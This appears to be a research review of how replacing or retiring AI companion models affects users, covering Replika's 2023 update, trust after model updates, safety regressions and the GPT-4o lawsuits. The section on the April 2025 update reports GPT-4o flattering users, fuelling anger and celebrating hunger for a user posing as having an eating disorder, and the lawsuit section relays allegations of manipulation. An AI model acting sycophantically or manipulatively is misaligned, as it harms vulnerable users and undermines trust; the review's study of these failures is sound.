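Software labelled posts as anxious or suicidal after learning which words and phrases are typical of communities such as r/SuicideWatch. No one in the communities studied received a diagnosis. The software was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests, but that can still mean many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts and the software is right about 90% of each kind, it finds 90 of the 100 but also flags 990 of the other 9,900. Only one flagged post in 12 is a true case.

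False alarms matter less if their rate stays constant, because they then affect the measurements before and after a change equally. But the rate may rise when a companion disappears. Soulmate's users described its closure as a death, and someone who writes "they killed him and I can't go on with this app" is using words that also appear in posts by suicidal people. Changes with high relational discontinuity are the most likely to prompt such language, so the software could exaggerate the difference that looks most alarming. Do and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the flagged posts.

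De Freitas and colleagues searched 12,793 posts from Replika communities in January and February 2023 for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I want to die". Matches rose from 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13%) before Replika removed erotic role-play to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) afterwards. The researchers also checked 100 posts on serious mental health effects, such as depression, by reading them. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, but 32 of those blamed it on changes to the user's Replika. Keyword searches therefore overcount distress, but some of the distress they find is real.

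### Changes in who posts

A community's share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody feels worse. In a community with 1,000 posts a day, 10 might express suicidal thoughts and 200 might be cheerful pictures of companions. If people stopped posting the pictures, the share expressing suicidal thoughts would rise from 1.00% (10 of 1,000) to 1.25% (10 of 800), a bigger increase than the average Do and colleagues found.

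Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Lovers* that posts sharing creative prompts and images fell sharply in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI after the release of GPT-5, while reactions to platform updates made up a growing share of the discussion. In the Replika communities, the number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374 after Replika removed erotic role-play. Many of the new posts may have come from people who rarely wrote when things were going well. Lai adds that people write public posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger for effect.

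Following the same accounts through a change would address much of this. Four of the five researchers behind the 30-change study also worked on *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which took a similar approach to the start of a relationship. It tracked 3,451 Replika users for a year before and after their first post in a Replika community and compared them with similar Reddit users. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased after people joined.

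People may have turned to Replika because their lives were getting worse, or the app may have made their lives worse. In either case, their distress in the weeks before a platform change is a poor estimate of how distressed they would be without a companion. The jump in distress measures what happens when a company changes a companion people already have, not whether they would have been better off never having had one.

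### How long the distress lasts

Do and colleagues stopped measuring after 14 days, so the fading they describe after that point is a projection. Findings from other studies differ on what happens later. In the Replika communities, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, except on one day. De Freitas and colleagues found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is a less likely explanation.

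Lee and colleagues scored the words in 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for how pleasant they were and how much control they conveyed. There was little immediate change when GPT-5 arrived, but both scores, which had been rising slowly, then began to fall. This is almost the opposite of a jump that fades. Pleasantness fell by only about 0.03 over 90 days on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two findings are compatible if a short shock and a slower loss of morale both occur. They also use different measures, and a community can become gloomier without more of its members writing about suicide. OpenAI began routing emotional conversations to other models in September 2025, so the later decline may be partly a reaction to that rather than to GPT-5.

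### A trial in which people gave up AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design so far. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices.

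Those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and were still less lonely two weeks after they got access back. Their emotional state did not change significantly. They also saw more people in person, and some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, the reverse of the pattern Sabety found for patients who lost a doctor.

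The trial covered very different users from the Reddit studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. More than 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers paid participants to stop using it and excluded anyone unwilling to do so for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many of the people who would have missed it most. Participants also knew they would get the same assistant back, unlike Jane, who lost her AI boyfriend when GPT-5 arrived.

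A company that surveyed its users after retiring a model might therefore find no harm on average, or even a small benefit, while a small minority of them were in serious distress.

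## Experiments on altered companions, advance warning and trust

Unlike the participants in that trial, Replika's users could not count on getting the same companion back in February 2023, when their companions suddenly began turning down sexual advances. The episode led to a series of experiments on why an updated companion can seem like someone else. Other researchers have tested whether advance warning makes losing an AI companion easier, and how well people adjust their trust when a system changes.

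### Replika's update and its partial reversal

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority gave Replika 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users in every country. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." The company gave no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

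Only paying subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but users of the free version also wrote that their companion's personality had changed. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let only people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts in Replika's Reddit communities rose from 23 to 141 a day after the update, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning refunds rose from three in the month before the update to 321 afterwards. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it with having lost their Replika altogether, although the app still worked.

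Boles was writing about a newer paper by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Do and colleagues cite it separately from the Replika paper. The newer paper covers 54,861 posts and adds a second event, the launch of GPT-5. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika communities and 15% in the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health.

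Both papers put the share of negative posts after Replika's update at about 38%. But the earlier paper's daily counts imply that the share before the update was about 25%, not 13%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on how researchers select and classify posts. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit probably react more strongly than the average user, but that he would expect the average user to react too.

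### Why an updated companion seems like someone else

De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one. They draw on psychological research in which people considered a change in someone's morality or personality more disruptive to that person's identity than a loss of memories. The same pattern appeared in judgments of loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. If people judge AI companions in the same way, a user can lose a companion even when the company preserves every stored memory, as Cheng Yu feared would happen if she moved Ai Rui to another program.

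To find out how much users had to lose, the researchers surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined never being able to interact with various things again. Their expected mourning on a 100-point scale was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, so the companion stood out for expected mourning rather than disappointment. The researchers recruited both groups in Replika's online communities, and the company's chief executive helped recruit the second, so the participants were probably more devoted than most users.

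The posts and surveys could not show how a change affects people who have not chosen to write about it, so the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend. Each imagined that the company had updated the app that day. In one version, the companion thought and acted as before. In another, it had turned cold, rejected attempts to spend time together and lost interest in deep conversation. Half of each group also read that users could return to the original companion. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

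| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning was still well above the level for an unchanged companion. Participants felt a strong break in identity even when they could go back (70 out of 100, compared with 23 for an unchanged companion). When nothing had changed, the option to return made people mourn more. De Freitas and colleagues suggest it made them suspect a hidden difference. A company that offers to undo every small update might therefore worry users who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

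Participants also valued the app less after the companion turned cold, which the researchers call devaluation. The statistical analysis linked both mourning and devaluation to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion's identity had changed. However, participants answered all the questions on the same page, so the analysis can't establish that this sense came first and caused the mourning and devaluation. The researchers had planned to test whether an option to return would ease mourning once people felt that the companion had changed. They concluded only after seeing the data that the option works earlier, by making the companion seem less changed.

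Their last experiment, with 302 companion users, tested updates that made the companion more capable. Some participants imagined that it had become much better at understanding language. Others imagined that it could now talk with over 8,000 other people at once and be deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
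| Better at understanding language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| In love with hundreds of users at once | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Better language skills made the companion seem considerably less like the old one, yet people hardly mourned. A companion can apparently become different without its user feeling bereaved, provided the relationship does not suffer. This suggests that identity discontinuity is only part of the explanation for grief. It is also good news for companies, since most version swaps aim to make a model more capable. (The update that upset people more is not far from the truth about existing companions, because one model already serves many users at once.)

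*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that some updates cause no grief because users can absorb a few mismatches into their existing idea of the companion, but that users may conclude it has gone when several of its most characteristic traits change together. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary experiment, where removing a companion's facial expressions disrupted its identity less than making it cold or removing erotic role-play did.

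All of these experiments asked people to predict how they would feel about an imaginary event, and people often overestimate how upset they will be. But reading a few sentences about a cold companion may affect people much less than actually being rejected by one that has been affectionate for a year. The comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than the scores.

### A warning before the companion disappears

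Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 participants interact with an AI companion in an immersive setting and then lose it, either suddenly or after advance notice. Those with notice felt significantly less loss, and the largest difference was in sadness. After statistical adjustment, the warning accounted for about 25% of the remaining variation in people's sense of loss. The researchers also found no short-term commercial drawback to giving notice.

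The warning seemed to help most where participants had a strong parasocial bond with the companion, meaning they responded to it socially, as if they knew it. Among these participants, the warning reduced the sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 among the others. Both are large effects by the usual conventions.

But the study had only 26 participants. If the groups were equal in size and half of each had a strong bond, the figure of 1.55 would come from comparing six or seven people with six or seven others, and chance could easily produce the gap between 1.55 and 0.81. With so few participants, a simple comparison reaches statistical significance only if the observed difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the study would either miss a moderate benefit or overestimate it.

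A bond formed during an experiment is also a poor substitute for one built over years of use. Participants had no daily routine built around the companion, no shared history with it and no reason to fear the following week without it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that companies typically train models to win approval in brief exchanges but deploy them for long-term use, and that features people enjoy at first may later lose their appeal or even harm them. After months of use, a participant who liked the companion in the laboratory might have grown bored with it or come to talk to it more than to anyone else.

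Kim's result for strongly attached participants suggests that notice would do more for people who had used a companion for years, who also have more to lose and more to prepare. De Freitas and colleagues found in another supplementary study that a perceived change of identity led to more mourning among subscribers, who had invested more in the app. Because notice given during an experiment is short, Kim's result supports giving people some chance to say goodbye but doesn't show how much notice a company should give.

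### When a better model makes people do worse

Even if they have no emotional bond with an AI, people who use it for decisions can lose their practical knowledge of when to rely on it. After an update, they may need a trust reset, which means relearning this.

Researchers had described this problem before chatbots became common. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

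To test the idea, the researchers paid online workers to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Marvin judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn from the results, such as always misjudging blue squares.

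Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better when the update only removed mistakes. When it introduced mistakes in new places, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

A simplified version of the game shows how this can happen. The old Marvin gets 20 of 100 objects wrong, all of them blue squares. An experienced player accepts his judgment on the other 80 and computes the blue squares, earning 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. The table compares two possible updates, both 85% accurate.

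| Version of Marvin | Mistakes | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 blue squares | $3.20 | – |
| Compatible update | 15 small blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 15 red circles | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a player with the old habits still computes all the blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts its judgment on the red circles, which it gets wrong. The player accepts 65 correct judgments and 15 mistakes, earning $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. A newcomer who blindly accepted everything would earn 85 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $1.00, so for a while players who know the old model well do worse than those who know nothing about it.

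Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. The incompatible update in the example scores 65/80, or 0.81. They calculated the score for real prediction tasks by training one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, one type of model became more accurate but scored only 0.40. Developers can raise the score by penalizing the new model during training for each mistake on a case the old model got right. The researchers found that a moderate penalty often reduces accuracy only slightly, while achieving a very high score can reduce it a lot.

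A chatbot's answers are harder to score than Marvin's, but an update can cause a similar problem. A user who has learned that an assistant is careful about drug interactions but poor at arithmetic may keep trusting it about medicines and checking its sums after an update. If its advice about medicines has become worse, that is also a safety regression. Players in the game could adapt because they found out about each mistake at once, but a person who asks about a rash or a quarrel with a sister may never learn that the answer was bad.

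### Why trust doesn't reset itself

Most people don't seem to be more cautious with a new model while they are still learning its weaknesses, though that would be sensible. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how to show users what has changed in an AI system, cites research in which people often kept trusting a system even after an update made it worse.

People also trust an AI adviser before they have any experience of it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on a language model's advice 83% of the time in the first round, and there was little sign that reliance grew with further use. In another, participants received feedback that the model had argued for a false position four rounds in a row. The model still persuaded those who had been unsure of their own answer 61% of the time. It persuaded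 those who were already very confident 21% of the time, compared with 44% without feedback. Feedback about an assistant's mistakes seems to protect people least when they are unsure, which is when they mostly turn to one.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail. People may not change their opinion of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. A company that only asked users whether they trusted the new model would miss the third failure. The paper also suggests that repeated use may entrench people's expectations, so long-standing users could be slower to notice that a model has changed.

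*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with very high trust in an AI assistant were the most likely to accept its wrong advice, while those with low trust were the most likely to reject good advice. A user angry that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o might therefore ignore its sound suggestion to see a doctor, while someone who had not noticed the change might follow bad advice.

Companies can try to repair trust, though most of the experiments concern robots that make mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective responses. When a robot promised to do better and then failed again, people lost more trust than if it had made no response. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained what went wrong, but disagreed about the right apology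 when a chatbot had made something up.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations as ways to repair trust. In one experiment with repeated failures, none of them restored trust to its original level. In another experiment it cites, the explanation that worked best blamed outside circumstances. Replika could truthfully have pointed to the Italian regulator in February 2023, but the finding also gives companies a reason to blame others for their own decisions.

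*Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that even a notice that the model has been updated can help restore trust after failures. This is a reason not to change models silently, but more trust is useful only if the new model deserves it. The doctor in the example by Bansal and colleagues needs to be told that the new system makes mistakes on elderly patients, and a cheerful message about 98% accuracy could make her less careful.

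An apology or explanation is also unlikely to bring back a lost companion. These experiments deal with trust that a system will perform well. A Replika user whose companion had turned cold might understand exactly why it changed and still miss the old one.

### Conflicting evidence on notice and the hope of return

Kim and colleagues found that a warning clearly reduced feelings of loss, but Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit from adequate notice across 19 platform changes. One likely reason is that companies don't give notice at random. They gave adequate notice of nearly half of the withdrawals but of none of the restrictions on topics, so users who were warned were often about to lose everything, which could hide a real benefit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, everyone lost the same thing.

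The two studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked the people who had lost the companion how they felt, while Do and colleagues measured the language of whole communities, including people barely affected by the change. A goodbye might make someone less sad without changing how often the rest of the community writes about anxiety. With 26 people in one study and 19 changes in the other, chance alone could also explain much of the disagreement.

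The newer paper by De Freitas and his colleagues found that the rise in negative posts was about half as large for ChatGPT, where OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, as for Replika, which gave no warning. The difference may not be due to advance warning, because OpenAI's advertising told people that a new model was coming, not that GPT-4o would disappear the same day. Replika's users were also more likely to have an intimate relationship with the product, which is the explanation Boles reports.

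The evidence on returning to an old companion also conflicts. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option to return reduced mourning. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could reverse a change often got stuck trying to repair it, and they recommend a clear ending. The findings may differ because of how certain the return was. Participants in the experiment read that the company would let them have the original companion back, while the people on Reddit could only hope for this. Replika's users were in that position for seven weeks before Luka let some of them go back. If certainty explains the difference, a company should either offer the old model at once, with an end date for access, or say plainly that it is not coming back.

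## Safety tests of old and new models

A company may have a good reason not to bring back an old model if the new one is safer. Companies usually support this claim with an average, such as the share of difficult messages that each model answered safely. But the average can improve while some people get worse answers than before. A case that the old model handled safely and the new one does not is called a safety regression.

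### How to count safety regressions

Suppose testers send the same 100 difficult messages to both models. The old model answers 80 of them safely and the new one 85.

| | New model safe | New model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model unsafe | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The new model safely answers 13 messages that the old one got wrong, but gets 8 wrong that the old one answered safely. The average shows only the net gain of five, which could also come from five fixes and no regressions, or from 20 fixes and 15 regressions. Of the 80 messages the old model answered safely, the new one answers 72 safely, which gives it 0.90 on the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed.

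It also matters which cases change. If the 13 fixes concern rude jokes and the 8 regressions concern people who mention harming themselves, the update has probably made the product more dangerous.

Existing users may see more regressions than newcomers, because people tend to stay with a model that handles their problems well. In the extreme case, everyone the old model served badly has already left, and the remaining 80 users go from 100% safe answers to 90%. The real effect is probably weaker, since people often can't tell that an answer was unsafe.

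Some apparent regressions are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If a model answers each of 100 messages safely nine times out of ten, testing the same model twice would produce about nine apparent regressions (100 × 0.9 × 0.1). Eight regressions from a single run are therefore weak evidence that a new model is less safe. Testers need to send each message many times and look for messages that the old model nearly always answers safely and the new one often doesn't.

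The choice of messages can also hide regressions completely. If testers used only the 20 messages that the old model got wrong, the new model would get 13 right. The score would rise from 0% to 65%, but the test would include none of the eight regressions.

OpenAI's published tests have some of this bias. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August and 3 October 2025, using cases chosen because existing models did not yet handle them ideally. The share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% in conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% in those about delusions, psychosis or mania. Ten of the other 11 categories also improved. The exception was extremism, where the share fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The October version also made up answers to factual questions more often,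 at a rate of 52% instead of 49%. That test had about 4,000 questions, so chance is a less likely explanation. Each of these figures is an average, so there may be more regressions within the categories that improved.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted conversations

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had less empathy than GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist designed 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. One was with a lonely retiree who checks in every day, another with a 17-year-old who has a history of self-harm. Each script had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three models, which produced 2,100 replies. EmpathyC, software that uses a language model as the judge, scored each reply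 on a ten-point scale.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Factual reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The models did not differ detectably in empathy. GPT-5-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis and significantly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. The overall score, a weighted average of six measures, showed no significant difference, so a company that looked only at that score would have missed both changes.

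The gaps were much larger at particular moments. When the 17-year-old began describing self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third messages, and missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every message in that conversation. In the retiree's conversation, GPT-4o fell from 10 on the first message to 4 on the eighth, as signs of dependence built up, while GPT-5-mini stayed close to 10.

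In the script about someone with panic attacks, the newer model scored lower on advice safety. GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64 and GPT-4o 9.68, and every GPT-4o run scored higher than every GPT-5-mini run. This is a safety regression by the study's standards, but it might not have harmed a real person. The scoring rules penalise a model for giving advice that should come from a professional, and someone who cannot get an appointment may be glad of a sensible suggestion.

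Keeman and Keeman think users missed GPT-4o because it was less predictable. Its crisis-detection scores varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, and its empathy scores slightly more. People may have remembered the occasional very perceptive reply and not noticed the failures. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody campaigned to keep o4-mini. They answer that few people used o4-mini as a companion, which is reasonable but leaves their explanation untested. Users may also have missed things that an empathy score doesn't measure, such as a model's jokes and rhythm.

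The scores call for caution, partly because no clinicians rated the replies for comparison. The paper cites research in which superficial features, especially apologetic wording, strongly affected which answers AI judges rated safer. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to detect a difference at the top of the scale. The statistical tests also treat the five runs of each script as separate conversations, though runs of the same script are likely to resemble each other. With only 14 scripts, the results are less certain than they would be with 2,100 independent replies.

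The tested models also differed from the ones users knew. The researchers tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the later version that ChatGPT users had in the summer of 2025. GPT-5-mini is a small model, whereas the default that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a larger GPT-5 model. The tested version of GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, before OpenAI's October improvements. The researchers initially tested o4-mini instead of GPT-4o because of a configuration error, and they kept its results after adding GPT-4o. All three models ran through the API with a short set of instructions, without ChatGPT's memory or the year of conversation that a devoted user would have had.

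Michael Keeman founded the company that makes EmpathyC, so he has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need this kind of testing. He and his co-author disclose this in the paper and write that they had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy. The scripts are public, so other researchers could repeat the test with human raters. Until someone does, the study is better evidence that averages can hide opposite changes than it is of how safe either model was for ChatGPT users.

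### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI's own tests missed a safety regression in an update to GPT-4o, which the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

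By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting less than a week could reach many people.

The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trained the update. During training, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

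Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because people enjoy flattery. Users remained satisfied while safety got worse, the reverse of what happened to the US veterans who lost their doctor.

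OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update because it expected few people to notice. It could undo the update quickly because it still had the previous version. This is a practical reason to keep an old model ready to use for some time after replacing it, even if users can no longer access it.

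### Changing models in the middle of a conversation

A company can also keep an old model and switch to a safer one only for risky conversations. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and the company said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly. Wu quotes him as saying that the system might switch models mid-chat when a conversation involved "sensitive and emotional topics".

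This is a version swap within a conversation, sometimes for a single reply. The second model can read what the user has just written, so little information is lost. Hospitals similarly move patients who get worse from an ordinary ward to intensive care, and few people would object to the change of doctor. But a conscious patient can see the new room and staff, while a ChatGPT user may only notice that their companion turned formal just after they mentioned something painful. If this happens often enough, the user may stop mentioning painful things.

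Routing could go wrong for Marta, the user who asked her assistant not to open with a crisis-line number. OpenAI trains its models to direct people at risk to crisis helplines. If the router sends her message to a model that opens with a helpline number, the reply would probably pass a safety test, but Marta would close the app. Her real warning sign, a short message about not sleeping, might not trigger the router.

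A router can also raise many false alarms, as did the software that looked for suicidal posts on Reddit. OpenAI estimates that 50 in every 100,000 messages (0.05%) show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 45 of those 50 but also wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would then move about 1,000 ordinary messages to another model, so roughly 96% of the switches would affect people who were not at risk. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the router also catches the other 45, but they would help explain why so many GPT-4o users resented it.

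### The safety case for retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI has published figures that favour moving people off GPT-4o altogether. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. After the October update it asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare replies in difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives their results:

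| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o | Number in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 39% | 677 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 507 |

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week, which would be 750,000 people at 500 million weekly users. Some of the strongest protests against losing GPT-4o may therefore have come from the people it served worst. The April update had already shown that people can like a model that is bad for them.

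The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI judged its own product against its own definition of a good answer. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, while coin tosses would match half the time. We also can't tell from the 52% reduction how common bad answers were to begin with, or whether the new model failed in cases that GPT-4o had handled well. If GPT-4o gave 200 bad answers and the new model gave 96, the new model could have fixed 130 of them and given 26 bad answers where GPT-4o had given good ones.

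The case for retiring GPT-4o was also much weaker in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed it, than at its final retirement in February 2026. OpenAI's largest reported improvements, of 65 to 80% in real conversations, are for the October version of GPT-5 relative to the August version, not to GPT-4o. In an automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the October version. Users who lost GPT-4o in August therefore moved to a model that still had many of the faults OpenAI would soon work to correct, whereas a safer model was available by February.

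Some changes that OpenAI counts as improvements feel like losses to users. In one of its sample conversations, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. Many clinicians would approve of that reply, but someone who regards the companion as a partner would probably find it cold. So if a company has deliberately removed part of what people were attached to, it cannot prevent all the grief by making the new model imitate the old one more closely.

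### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's safety. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

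One of the four was Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The alleged cause therefore includes the switch to the same model whose removal #keep4o users opposed.

Other cases concern medical advice. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued over the drug combinations that killed him, which they allege GPT-4o recommended. They also allege that OpenAI removed safety measures to keep people using the product, according to PPC Land (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT planned how she should come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. GPT-4o had the highest average score for advice safety in Keeman and Keeman's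 test, but a model that averages 9.7 out of 10 can still make a rare fatal mistake.

California has brought many of the cases together before one court in San Francisco to address their shared claim that GPT-4o is a defective product. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes this coordination in its *Case Update*. In July 2026 lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A federal judge has refused to halt a separate wrongful-death case while the state cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that the risks OpenAI knew about may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others.

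Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. On the same day, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed one of four new private suits. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

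The complaints are allegations, and they concern some of the worst things that have happened to ChatGPT users. They can't show how often GPT-4o harmed people, how many it helped or whether its successors do better. The trials may produce better evidence if OpenAI has to disclose its internal tests. A company that faces dozens of suits over one model has a legal reason to withdraw it, whether or not that would benefit its current users.

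### Removing an unsafe clinician

Suppose a clinic discovers that a popular therapist often misses signs that her patients are suicidal. The clinic should not let her continue just because her patients like her, and the danger may be too great to allow even a farewell session. But her patients still need care immediately. They have lost someone they trusted, and some may have been getting worse without anyone noticing. A responsible clinic would identify the patients most at risk, call them first and tell their new therapists what had gone wrong.

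When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it did part of this by making a replacement immediately available in the same app. It is harder for an AI company to find the people most at risk. OpenAI's tools for estimating how many users are heavily attached to ChatGPT might also identify some who need extra help with the change, but many people would object to a company singling them out based on their private conversations. A less intrusive option is to tell everyone why the company is retiring the model and where to find support.

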